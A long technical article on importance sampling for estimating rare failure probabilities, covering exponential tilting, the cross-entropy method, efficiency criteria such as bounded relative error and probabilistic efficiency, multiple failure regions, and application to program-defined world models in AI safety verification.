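# Importance sampling for rare failures: exponential tilting, the cross-entropy method and their use on program-defined models

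## Why rare failures call for a different sampling distribution

Importance sampling estimates a quantity under one probability distribution by drawing samples from another. Physicists simulating particles passing through matter used forerunners of it as early as 1949. Engineers, insurers and banks now use it largely for rare events, such as a blackout, a bridge collapse or an insurer's ruin. Ordinary simulation hardly ever produces such events, so the analyst simulates from a distribution that makes them common, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change in distribution.

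Whether people can ignore a small probability of failure depends on how often they run the risk. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, consider AI agents that act for more than a billion users at once. At that scale, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per run can produce many failures.

### What ordinary simulation costs

Let x stand for everything random in one run of a system, and let f be its density under the nominal distribution, the one that the model itself specifies. The failure region is the set of outcomes x on which the failure occurs. Write I(x) = 1 for outcomes in that region and I(x) = 0 for all others. The failure probability is then the expectation of this indicator:

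p = E[I(X)] = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

Plain Monte Carlo runs the model n times and takes the fraction of runs that fail. Each run is a coin flip with variance p(1−p), so the fraction has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). That looks tiny when p is tiny, but an error of one in a million is no use if the answer is one in ten million. What matters is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by p:

relative error = √((1−p)/(np))

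Plain Monte Carlo needs n ≈ 100/p runs to estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error of 10%. For p = 10⁻⁷, that is about 10⁹ runs, or some 32 years on a single processor at one second per run.

If we stop early, after a million runs with p = 10⁻⁷, we will see no failures about 90% of the time. The estimate and both ends of the usual confidence interval are then zero. Haugh (2017), in *Further Variance Reduction Methods*, gives an example from August 2007, when Goldman Sachs's finance chief attributed a fund's losses to "25 standard deviation moves" on several days in a row. If returns followed a normal distribution, a simulation would need about 3.26 × 10¹³⁷ draws on average to produce one such move.

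Importance sampling changes the sampling distribution, whereas multilevel splitting, a separate family of methods, keeps the nominal distribution and copies the runs that come closest to failure.

### Changing the distribution and correcting for it

Choose another density q, the proposal, and multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an expectation under q. The ratio w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, or likelihood ratio. So the analyst draws x₁, …, xₙ from q and computes

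p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

A failure that the proposal produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth.

The division is defined only where q is above zero. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) states the condition that q(x) = 0 must imply I(x) f(x) = 0. Every failure that can happen under the nominal distribution must therefore be possible under the proposal, but q may be zero outside the failure region. If the condition holds, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p, whatever the value of n. If q misses part of the failure region, the estimator converges to the probability of the part that q covers, and drawing more samples will not reveal the missing part. For people who do not know the failure region, Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, suggests the "safe harbour" of keeping q positive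 wherever f is.

Being unbiased does not make an estimator good. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) [∫ I(x) w(x) f(x) dx − p²]

and the integral blows up if q is small where failures are fairly likely under f. The variance vanishes for exactly one choice of q, the nominal distribution conditioned on failure:

q⋆(x) = I(x) f(x)/p

Every draw from this zero-variance distribution is a failure and has weight f(x)/q⋆(x) = p, so a single draw would give p exactly. We cannot use this distribution directly, because computing the weight requires p, the probability we want to estimate. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, point out that Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the failure region in small random steps, can produce approximate draws from q⋆ without requiring p. These draws do not give an estimate of p on their own, but they can help fit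 a proposal whose density is computable.

### A standard normal above 5

If Z is a standard normal variable and a failure occurs when Z exceeds 5, the failure probability is p ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling then needs 100/p ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸ draws for a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal with mean 5 and variance 1. For a normal that moves from mean 0 to mean μ, the two densities divide to give

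w(x) = exp(−μx + μ²/2), which for μ = 5 is exp(−5x + 12.5)

Half the draws exceed 5. One that lands just above 5 has weight 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, one at 6 only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the draws below 5 count zero. To find the variance, put the weight into the integral above and complete the square in the exponent:

∫ I(x) w(x) f(x) dx = e²⁵ · P(Z > 10) ≈ (7.20 × 10¹⁰)(7.62 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 5.49 × 10⁻¹³

Dividing by p² ≈ 8.22 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 leaves 5.68. The relative error is therefore √(5.68/n), which reaches 10% at n ≈ 570. Plain sampling needs about 600,000 times as many draws for the same error. For the 25-standard-deviation event, Haugh moves the mean to 25 and, with ten million draws, gets a 95% confidence interval of 3.053 × 10⁻¹³⁸ to 3.074 × 10⁻¹³⁸.

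### Measuring the distance to the ideal proposal

Since q⋆ is out of reach, most methods look for something near it, and the usual measure of nearness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two densities a and b it is the expected log ratio, taken under the density that comes first:

D(a‖b) = ∫ a(x) ln[a(x)/b(x)] dx

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. The forward divergence D(q⋆‖q) averages over failures in their true proportions, and is infinite if the proposal q gives zero probability to any set of failures that has positive probability under q⋆. The reverse divergence D(q‖q⋆) averages over draws from the proposal, and is infinite if q has a positive probability of drawing a non-failure. For the normal with mean 5, the forward divergence is 1.63 and the reverse divergence is infinite, because half the draws are below 5 and so are not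 failures.

It matters whether a method minimises the forward or the reverse divergence. Suppose that failure means a standard normal variable landing above +5 or below −5, and that the proposal is the standard normal conditioned on exceeding +5. The reverse divergence is only ln 2, about 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite because the proposal never samples failures below −5. The estimator returns exactly half the true probability every time, so the error can't be detected from the spread of the estimates.

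The forward divergence also governs the number of draws. By a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis, which Beh and colleagues refine, importance sampling needs roughly exp(D(q⋆‖q)) draws before the estimate settles near the truth. For plain sampling that is 1/p, or 3.5 million in the normal example, and for the proposal with mean 5 it is about 5. This is a rough scale, well short of what 10% accuracy takes, but it ranks proposals sensibly. The same calculation for other means gives:

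| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws above 5 | D(q⋆‖q) | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | 15.1 | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.0 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6 | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 5.6 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 99.99997% | 13.2 | 120 million |

With a proposal mean of 10, almost every draw is a failure, but the method is nearly as bad as plain sampling. Under the original distribution, failures cluster just above 5 (their average is 5.19), where this proposal rarely samples. A draw at 5 has weight 1, which is 3.5 million times the probability being estimated. A few samples therefore carry almost all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy. The proposal's spread can do similar damage. Haugh warns that tails that are too thin can make the estimator's variance infinite, and in this example that happens once the proposal's own variance drops below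 one half.

Owen encountered degeneracy on a less artificial problem, estimating the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. Owen first made all ten tasks four times as long on average. Of 10,000 runs, one had 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was equivalent to about five equally weighted runs. No other common factor worked well either. Owen then used knowledge of how the project runs late and lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain on which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimated probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of plain sampling.

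### Models written as programs

Software projects and normal variables have short mathematical descriptions, but many systems whose failures people worry about are described by code instead. A program-defined world model is a program that makes random choices and outputs a possible course of events in an environment. One for a power grid might draw tomorrow's temperature, then the demand for electricity given that temperature, then whether each line fails, then a repair time for each failed line, and output whether the lights went out. The list of random choices in one run is its execution trace. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so the importance sampling identity still holds with the trace in place of x.

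*Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) traces such models back to Church, a programming language for random processes. Language models can now write the code, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, lists as an advantage that people can inspect and replay the result. Much of this code is deterministic, so there is no failure probability to estimate unless the inputs are random. *CASSANDRA* (2026) tries to handle randomness by joining code for the predictable part of an environment to a probabilistic model of the rest. *One Life to Learn* (2025) tries to do so by building the transition from one state to the next as a weighted product of small programs.

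These models matter for guaranteed safe AI, an AI safety research approach that David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024. It has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. If the world model contains random choices, a flat ban on failure is often impossible to satisfy, because some unlucky run will violate it. We can then ask how probable a specified failure is and whether that probability is below an agreed limit. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, also aims at quantitative guarantees for code, control systems and models that AI produces. An importance sampling estimate is weaker than a certificate because it has statistical error. It also misses any hazard that the program's author left out.

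### Three views of where the proposal comes from

It is easy to see where to put the proposal distribution in the normal example, but much harder for a real system, and researchers disagree about where to look.

Applied probabilists and structural reliability engineers start by analysing mathematically how the system fails. They mainly use large deviations theory, which identifies the most probable way for a rare event to happen. Their standard technique is exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by an exponential factor to move its mean towards the event, as in the shift from 0 to 5 above. When the analysis succeeds, it can come with a proof that the computation needed stays manageable as the event gets rarer.

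Rubinstein, Kroese and other developers of the cross-entropy method prefer to adapt the proposal from samples. They choose a family of distributions, simulate, fit the member with the smallest estimated forward divergence from q⋆, and repeat with increasingly strict thresholds until they reach the actual failure threshold. This requires little theory, but it needs a score for how close each run came to failing. Yang and colleagues also learn their proposal, by altering a language model's internal parameters until it produces the failure more often. They have tested this on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

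Researchers in probabilistic verification and probabilistic programming work from the model's written description. It specifies every random choice, so they can change the probabilities command by command. They can also derive a smaller model from the description, solve it, and use the solution to guide sampling in the original model.

These views differ in high dimension because a run's weight is the product of one factor per random choice. Suppose a run has 100 independent random choices, and changing the distribution of each one raises the relative second moment of the weight by 10%. Together the changes raise it by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800. Yang and colleagues describe the same build-up over the words of a long text, and Kroese and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a serious obstacle. Changing the distributions of only the choices that cause the failure, as Owen did with the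 critical path, keeps the other factors at one, but a person or an algorithm has to identify those choices.

When a program's branches and loops depend on randomness, one run may make ten random choices and the next ten thousand. A fixed list of parameters has no entry for a choice that occurs only in some runs. Every choice comes from a command in the program text, but a command inside a loop may need a different change to its sampling distribution on the first pass than on the hundredth.

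For some systems, nobody knows where the failure regions are. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Estimating the probability is the most demanding, since the estimate has to account for every kind of failure that contributes much to p. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates become less stable when the failure region has several separate parts. Owen gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, where failure means that the larger one exceeds 6. Each variable is equally likely to cause a failure, but the cross-entropy method moved its proposal towards only one of the two failure regions and estimated about half the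 true probability. The weights in such a run can look normal, because draws from the missed region, which would have very large weights, almost never occur.

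## How the efficiency of a rare-event estimator is measured

With the proposal's mean moved to 5, about 570 draws estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 with a relative error of 10%. Designers of importance samplers usually also want to know how many draws they would need if the threshold rose to 6, 8 or 25 and the proposal's mean rose with it. The number might stay in the hundreds, or it might grow towards the 1/p of plain Monte Carlo, where p is the probability of the event. The standard criteria are based on how the estimator's variance behaves as p goes to 0. Several later papers argue that the variance is a poor guide to efficiency, and in some simple cases it leads to the wrong conclusion.

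### Criteria that follow the variance

Write M for the relative second moment of a single draw:

M = E_q[I(X) w(X)²] / p²

M is never below 1, and M − 1 is the relative variance. An average of n draws has relative error √((M − 1)/n), so a relative error of 10% requires 100(M − 1) draws. In the normal example, M is 6.68. The usual efficiency criteria describe how M changes over a sequence of problems whose probabilities shrink to 0.

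| Criterion | Condition as p → 0 | Draws for a fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing relative error | M → 1 | eventually one |
| Bounded relative error | M stays below a constant | stay below a constant |
| Logarithmic efficiency | ln M / ln(1/p) → 0 | grow more slowly than any power of 1/p |
| None (plain Monte Carlo) | M = 1/p | grow as 1/p |

Logarithmic efficiency compares only exponents, so M can still grow considerably as p falls. In most of the theory, p falls exponentially in some measure of size, such as the number of random variables in a sum. Then ln(1/p) is proportional to that size, and M may grow as any fixed power of it. If M grows as the cube of ln(1/p), going from p = 10⁻⁷ to p = 10⁻¹⁴ doubles the logarithm and multiplies the number of draws by eight, while plain Monte Carlo needs ten million times as many. Moving a normal's mean to the threshold is logarithmically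 efficient but does not have bounded relative error, because M grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, use logarithmic efficiency because bounded relative error is sometimes too strict to achieve. L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, point out that bounded relative error does not control the variance of the sample variance, so an efficient estimator can still have unreliable error bars. They define stronger versions of the criterion that also control higher moments. *Efficiency of importance sampling estimators* ranks bounded relative error below bounded normal approximation, which concerns whether the normal approximation behind the usual confidence interval stays accurate.

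The relative variance is also a measure of distance. For a failure x, the weight divided by p equals q⋆(x)/q(x), so

M − 1 = ∫ q⋆(x)²/q(x) dx − 1

and the right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence from the zero-variance distribution q⋆ to the proposal q. If it goes to 0, the proposal converges to q⋆. The reverse does not hold: L’Ecuyer and colleagues give counterexamples in which a proposal approximates q⋆ reasonably well and the estimator is still inefficient. The reason is that the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio q⋆/q over failures, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence averages its logarithm. One region where the ratio is enormous can dominate the first average even if it holds almost none of the failure probability.

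### Counting draws with the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, put the rule of roughly exp(D) draws, where D = D(q⋆‖q), in a precise form. If n = exp(D + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln[q⋆(Y)/q(Y)] > D + t/2)

Here Y is a failure drawn from q⋆, and D is the average log ratio over such failures, so the second term is small when few failures have a log ratio far above D. A companion inequality shows that with only exp(D − t) draws, the estimate is probably too low if few failures have a log ratio far below D.

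In the normal example the log ratio of a failure at x is −5x + 12.5 + ln(1/p). The average failure is at φ(5)/p ≈ 5.187, where φ is the standard normal density, so

D ≈ −5(5.187) + 12.5 + 15.065 ≈ 1.63, and exp(D) ≈ 5.1

The inequality guarantees an average error of 10% only with about 51,000 draws or more. This is far too cautious, since by the variance formula 570 draws are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find sharp error bounds.

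They compare the divergence with the variance using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. To estimate the distribution of heads in N flips of this coin, we flip a fair coin N times for each draw and reweight the results. The divergence gives a required sample size of about exp(0.082N), and the variance gives exp(0.148N). For 100 flips, that is 3,700 draws against 2.8 million, and the gap grows exponentially with N. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 in this example, so the theorem determines the figure of 3,700 only to within a factor of about 50 in either direction.

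Beh and colleagues close that gap with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Along a sequence of problems, with all convergence in probability,

p̂/p → 1 if and only if q⋆(Y)/(n q(Y)) → 0

The quantity on the right is what the failure Y would add to p̂/p if the proposal drew it once. So the estimate converges exactly when a typical failure adds a negligible fraction of the true probability. With the proposal mean at 5, a failure's weight is at most 13p, so one failure among 570 draws adds at most 2.3% of the true probability. With the mean at 10 and the same number of draws, a single draw at 5.19, where failures typically occur, would add about 950 times the true probability.

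The condition also determines when exp(D) draws are too few. If the fluctuations of the log ratio are unbounded, as in the coin example when N is large, ln n must exceed D by an amount that grows faster than those fluctuations. If they are bounded, the theorem places the cut-off within the range that Chatterjee and Diaconis left unresolved. Beh and colleagues also show that the expected number of failures in the sample can grow without bound while the estimate fails to converge, so seeing many failures is weak evidence of convergence.

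### A good proposal with infinite variance

Beh and colleagues then let p go to 0 in the hyperplane case, where failure means that a standard Gaussian vector goes further than α in one fixed direction, as in the normal example but with a rising threshold. The Gaussian proposal with the smallest D has the same mean and covariance as the failures. For α = 5, its mean in the failure direction is 5.19 and its variance in that direction is only 0.033. As α grows, D tends to ½ ln(2π/e) ≈ 0.42. The estimate therefore converges as long as the sample size n goes to infinity, however slowly, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs n to grow faster than 1/p. They do not know whether the same holds for failure regions of other shapes.

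At α = 5 this proposal has D ≈ 0.39, compared with 1.63 for the proposal with variance 1, but its M is infinite because its variance is below one half. Failures above 6 make up 0.34% of p, yet only about three draws in a million land there, each with roughly a thousand times the average weight. This has little practical effect in small samples. With a thousand draws, the estimate is typically within about 3% of the true value, while the proposal with variance 1 has a relative error of 7.5%.

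As n grows, the thin tail eventually keeps the error from shrinking at the usual rate. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than importance sampling once n is large enough for both to converge, because plain Monte Carlo's weights have finite moments of every order. For p = 10⁻⁷, this would matter only well beyond ten million draws, and importance sampling is meant to avoid needing that many.

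In practice, nobody knows the right Gaussian in advance. Their formulas show that pointing the proposal 10 degrees away from the failure direction does little harm at a threshold of 5, where D rises from 0.39 to 1.3, but makes the estimator unusable at a threshold of 25, where D rises from 0.42 to about 65.

### Replacing the variance with the chance of a large error

Bai and colleagues trace the strictness of variance criteria to Chebyshev's inequality, which shows that a large error is unlikely when the variance is small. But a large error can be unlikely even when the variance is huge.

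One of their examples, scaled to the threshold of 5, counts values above 5 or below −10 as failures. The proposal is still the normal with mean 5. The lower region holds about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the failure probability, and the proposal reaches it less than once in 10⁵⁰ draws. But a draw there would have a weight above 10²⁷, and that possibility alone raises M from 6.68 to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays at 1.63. Judged by variance, the method is now far worse than plain Monte Carlo, although it works exactly as before in any simulation that anyone could run.

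Bai and colleagues propose an alternative criterion, probabilistic efficiency, which is defined by the error itself. Let δ_ε be the smallest bound that the relative error stays within with probability at least 1 − ε. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if some sample size that grows more slowly than any power of 1/p makes δ_ε go to 0 for every ε as the failure probability p goes to 0. It is weakly efficient if such a sample size keeps δ_ε below 1 in the limit for every ε. Logarithmic efficiency implies strong probabilistic efficiency. Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard large deviations assumptions, a proposal aimed only at the most probable failure point is strongly efficient, even if less probable failure regions exist.

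Finding every failure region can take a very long time. One experiment estimated the probability that a small neural network trained to read handwritten digits would misread an image after random noise was added to all 784 pixels. The search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, the locally most probable failures that together account for the failure region, and it was still unfinished. Proposals that used between 1 and 41 of these points gave almost the same estimates, which agreed with plain Monte Carlo where that was feasible. However, nearly 1% of draws from the one-point proposal still landed in failures belonging to the other points. The experiment is good evidence that close neighbours can be left out of the proposal, but weaker evidence about distant regions.

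A weakly efficient estimator can have a narrow confidence interval and still miss much of the failure probability. Bai and colleagues studied a random walk that could fail by straying too far in either direction, but aimed the proposal at one side only. Their estimates were 47% to 52% of the reference values, with narrow confidence intervals. At the rarest setting, the estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.6 × 10⁻⁸, against a reference value of 1.93 × 10⁻⁷. This estimator meets the definition of weak efficiency, as would one that always misses 99% of the failure probability. Weak efficiency may be enough for someone who wants a rough magnitude, but not for checking a system against an agreed limit.

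Strong efficiency also has a drawback: it relies on the sample being too small to reach the neglected regions. In a one-sided version of the walk, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 89% of the time at one noise level. Bai and colleagues recommend the new criterion as a complement to the variance criteria, which they consider safer wherever all the dominating points can be found.

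### Too few draws from a poor proposal

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study how an estimate behaves before it converges. They let the number of draws grow as a fixed power of 1/p and find that a poor proposal can go wrong in two ways. If its mean falls short of the threshold, the estimate is zero until the sample is large enough to contain failures. If its mean is too far beyond the threshold, failures appear immediately, but only extreme ones, so the estimate approximates the probability of a smaller event inside the failure region.

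The second kind of error is harder to notice. A thousand draws from the normal with mean 10 seldom go much below 7, so the estimate is typically around 2 × 10⁻¹¹, some ten thousand times too low. The estimate rises as the sample grows. The sample variance may not reveal the error, because the sample does not yet contain the draws that would increase it. Choi and Glynn warn that a rule that stops the simulation when the sample relative variance falls below a limit can stop it too early.

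They propose a different diagnostic, logarithmic relative accuracy, which depends on the sampling budget. Suppose the event concerns the average of k independent variables and the budget is e^(rk) draws. Then

LRA(r) = lim −(1/k) ln|p̂/p − 1| as k → ∞

so a value of δ means a relative error of about e^(−δk). An estimator is logarithmically efficient exactly when LRA(r) = r/2 for every r, which is the familiar rule that the error falls with the square root of the number of draws.

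For other estimators, the curve can flatten. With k = 25, one of the paper's examples amounts to estimating the probability of a value above 5 or below −6 by sampling from the normal with mean 5. The error falls as usual until about half a million draws, when it reaches 0.34%, the share of failures that lie below −6. It then stays at that level because the proposal would need more than 10²⁷ draws to reach that side. Plain Monte Carlo samples both sides in their true proportions and becomes more accurate at around 3 × 10¹¹ draws. Which method is better depends on the budget and the accuracy required, and few people estimating a rare failure need an error below 0.34%. On this logarithmic scale, a mixture of several proposals is as accurate as the best of them at each budget. Calculating the curve requires a large deviations analysis of the failure, so the curve is more useful for comparing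 designs than for checking a finished run.

### One model instead of a family

Bounded relative error, logarithmic efficiency and probabilistic efficiency describe a family of problems indexed by rarity. One model with one specified failure has a single p and a single M, and calling a single number bounded is meaningless. For example, the normal proposal with mean 5 belongs to a logarithmically efficient family if the mean rises with the threshold, and to an inefficient one if the mean stays at 5. At a threshold of 5, both families contain this proposal, and it needs 570 draws in either case.

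To apply the theory, the analyst must place the model in a family, for instance by raising a threshold or shrinking the noise, as Bai and colleagues did with the digits. A program that returns only whether a blackout occurred has no threshold to raise. There are many ways to make its random choices less likely to cause a blackout, and each gives a different family. The criteria also apply to a fixed proposal, while adaptive methods learn a slightly different one in each run. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, adapt bounded relative error to that case by requiring it to hold with high probability over the learning.

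For a single model, M and D are still well defined, but computing either requires knowledge of q⋆, which the analyst doesn't have. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this limitation of their theorem. They are more critical of the usual substitute, the variance estimated from the draws. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, independent of the target and the proposal, at which the estimated variance is very probably below that tolerance. Their bound on this size is astronomically large, so the proof matters mainly in principle, but the coin example shows the problem at ordinary sizes. There, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million draws and did not reflect the actual error.

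They suggest computing the largest weight as a share of the total, averaging it over repeated simulations, and trusting the estimate only when this average is small, say below 1%. For random self-avoiding paths on a 10 × 10 grid, it was still above 20% at a thousand draws and tiny at a hundred thousand. A small share is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Suppose the proposal picks uniformly among a million outcomes, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A thousand draws will almost always miss that one outcome, so all the weights are equal and the largest share is 0.1%, even though the estimate omits half the total.

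## Deriving the proposal from large deviations: exponential tilting

Proving that a proposal is efficient requires a bound on the weights of all failures, including those the simulation never draws. Exponential tilting makes this possible because the weight becomes a simple function of the quantity that defines the failure. If the analyst also knows the most likely way to fail, one short calculation gives both the proposal and the proof.

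### Tilting an average

Suppose that X₁, …, X_k are independent with the same density f, and that failure means their average reaches a level a above its expected value. The cumulant generating function of one variable is

ψ(θ) = ln E[e^(θX)]

and the tilted density is

f_θ(x) = e^(θx − ψ(θ)) f(x)

A positive θ makes large values more likely, and subtracting ψ(θ) makes the density integrate to one. The tilted mean is the derivative ψ′(θ), which rises with θ. For a standard normal variable, ψ(θ) = θ²/2, and tilting moves the mean to θ without changing the variance, as in the earlier shift from 0 to 5. For an exponential variable with mean 1, ψ(θ) = −ln(1−θ), and the tilted variable is exponential with mean 1/(1−θ).

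Large deviations theory uses the same function to measure how improbable an average is. The rate function is

J(a) = max over θ of [θa − ψ(θ)]

The maximum occurs where ψ′(θ) = a, so the maximising tilt has mean a. Cramér's theorem states that −(1/k) ln p → J(a) as k grows, so p shrinks roughly like e^(−kJ(a)). J(a) is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(f_θ‖f), the smallest divergence from f of any distribution with mean a. In this sense, the tilted distribution describes the most likely way for the average to reach a.

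To prove efficiency, start with the weight of a run. Dividing the k nominal densities by the k tilted ones gives

w = exp(−θS + kψ(θ)), where S = X₁ + … + X_k

Every failure has S ≥ ka. For positive θ, its weight therefore satisfies

w ≤ exp(−k[θa − ψ(θ)])

The best bound comes from the θ that maximises the bracket, which is the tilt with mean a. No failure then weighs more than e^(−kJ(a)), so the second moment of the estimator is at most e^(−2kJ(a)), and

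M ≤ e^(−2kJ(a)) / p²

By Cramér's theorem, p² equals e^(−2kJ(a)) up to a factor that grows or shrinks more slowly than any exponential in k. So ln M grows more slowly than k, while ln(1/p) grows in proportion to k. Therefore ln M / ln(1/p) goes to 0, and the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

For example, suppose that a crew makes ten repairs in sequence, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one hour, and that failure means a total of at least 30 hours. The average repair time must reach 3 hours, so θ = 2/3 and the proposal draws each time from an exponential distribution with mean 3. The true probability is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ and M is 8.9, so about 790 draws give a relative error of 10%, compared with 14 million for plain Monte Carlo. The large deviations formula alone would give a poor estimate, e^(−10J(3)) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 17 times too high, but the theory needs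 to supply only the correct exponent because the simulation estimates the remaining factor.

Siegmund published the first result of this kind in 1976, for the probability that a random walk reaches a high level before a low one. According to Sadowsky's *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (1996), Siegmund's work showed that only one tilt is asymptotically optimal. In 1990 Bucklew, Ney and Sadowsky extended this result to all proposals that draw the variables independently from a common distribution, so no other such distribution does as well on the exponential scale. In the same year Sadowsky and Bucklew treated more general random quantities, including vectors.

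The tilt with mean a minimises only a bound on the variance. Fuh, Teng and Wang (2013), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation with Applications*, derive the tilt that minimises the variance itself and find that its mean lies slightly inside the failure region. For the event that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, their formula gives a mean of 5.10, which reduces the number of draws needed by less than 1%. The correction matters more for events with probabilities around one in a hundred or one in a thousand. A more serious limit is that ψ(θ) must be finite. For heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, it is infinite for every positive θ, so there is no exponential tilt towards large values.

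### Dominating points

The proof uses only one fact about the failure region: no failure has a larger weight than the most probable one. In several dimensions θ becomes a vector, and the weight depends on the run through the product θ·x, where x is now the vector of averages. The same argument works if the most probable failure point x\* satisfies

θ·(x − x\*) ≥ 0 for every failure x

Geometrically, the whole failure region lies on the far side of a flat surface through x\*. Sadowsky calls such an x\* a dominating point. Under the usual regularity conditions, a convex failure region always has one. Sadowsky also proves, under regularity conditions, that the tilt is efficient for every moment of the estimator if and only if there is a dominating point. This includes the fourth moment, on which reliable error bars depend.

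A single tilt can have an efficient variance without a dominating point. Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, give a condition for this that is necessary and sufficient under mild assumptions about the region. For averages of standard normal vectors, the tilt towards x\* is efficient exactly when no failure lies inside the ball centred at −x\* whose radius is twice the distance from the origin to x\*. The point x\* lies on the boundary of this ball. They also prove that no single tilt is efficient if two points tie for most probable failure, provided the rate function and its counterpart ψ are strictly convex.

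Guyader and Touchette (2021), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, extend the analysis to proposals that are not tilts. They find that an efficient proposal must both make failure typical and limit how much the log weight fluctuates among failures. An ordinary tilt easily meets the second condition when there is a dominating point, since the weight then depends only on the average. They also construct two efficient proposals whose weights do fluctuate, which shows that an efficient proposal need not be a tilt.

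### When there is more than one way to fail

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that tilting towards the most likely way to fail, the usual advice for years, can work very badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance in their examples can fall more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, or even rise, and it can also be infinite. All the examples allow more than one way to fail, and the tilt neglects the less probable ones.

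Dieker and Mandjes give a simple case with k pairs of independent standard normal variables. Failure means that the average of the first components exceeds 1.5 or the average of the second exceeds 1. The most probable failure has a first average of 0 and a second of 1. If we tilt towards it, the number of draws required by the variance formula grows as e^(7k/8), compared with e^(k/2) for plain Monte Carlo.

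In one dimension it is easy to see where the trouble begins. Let failure mean that a standard normal variable lands above 5 or below some negative threshold, and sample from the normal with mean 5. The ball becomes the interval from −15 to 5, so failures between −15 and −5 spoil the efficiency. Guyader and Touchette give the same limit, at three times the upper threshold. Extending the calculation shows how the method degrades if both thresholds grow in proportion:

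| Lower threshold when the upper one is 5 | Behaviour of the tilt towards the upper region |
|---|---|
| −15 or below | Logarithmically efficient |
| −15 to −13.7 | Inefficient, but better than plain Monte Carlo |
| −13.7 to −12.1 | Variance falls more slowly than plain Monte Carlo's |
| −12.1 to −5 | Variance rises as failure becomes rarer |

Take the earlier case with a lower threshold of −6, where the lower region contributes only 0.34% of the failure probability of 2.876 × 10⁻⁷. Its part of the second moment is

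e²⁵ · P(Z > 1) ≈ (7.20 × 10¹⁰)(0.159) ≈ 1.14 × 10¹⁰

Dividing by p² gives a relative variance of about 1.4 × 10²³. By the usual formula, a 10% relative error would require 10²⁵ draws, compared with 350 million for plain Monte Carlo. But a real run almost never reaches the lower region, and after 570 draws its estimate would be only 0.34% too low on average, with a random error of about 10%.

Raising the lower threshold to −5 makes the run miss half of the true probability, yet the relative variance is 1.1 × 10²³, slightly smaller than before. The variance therefore does not distinguish a negligible omission from one that halves the answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the zero-variance distribution does, since it is 1.8 with the threshold at −6 and 27 at −5. But computing it requires knowing about the lower region, so we cannot conclude from the simulation alone that the neglected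 failures are unimportant.

### Mixing several tilts

The most direct remedy is to tilt towards every important way of failing. For each run, the simulation picks one of several tilts at random, draws the run from it and computes the weight from the density of the whole mixture:

w(x) = f(x) / [π₁q₁(x) + … + π_m q_m(x)]

Here πᵢ is the probability of picking tilt qᵢ. The denominator is at least πᵢqᵢ(x), so a failure's weight is at most 1/πᵢ times its weight under tilt i alone. If every failure lies on the far side of the flat surface for at least one chosen point, the earlier bound holds for every failure up to these constant factors, and the mixture is logarithmically efficient.

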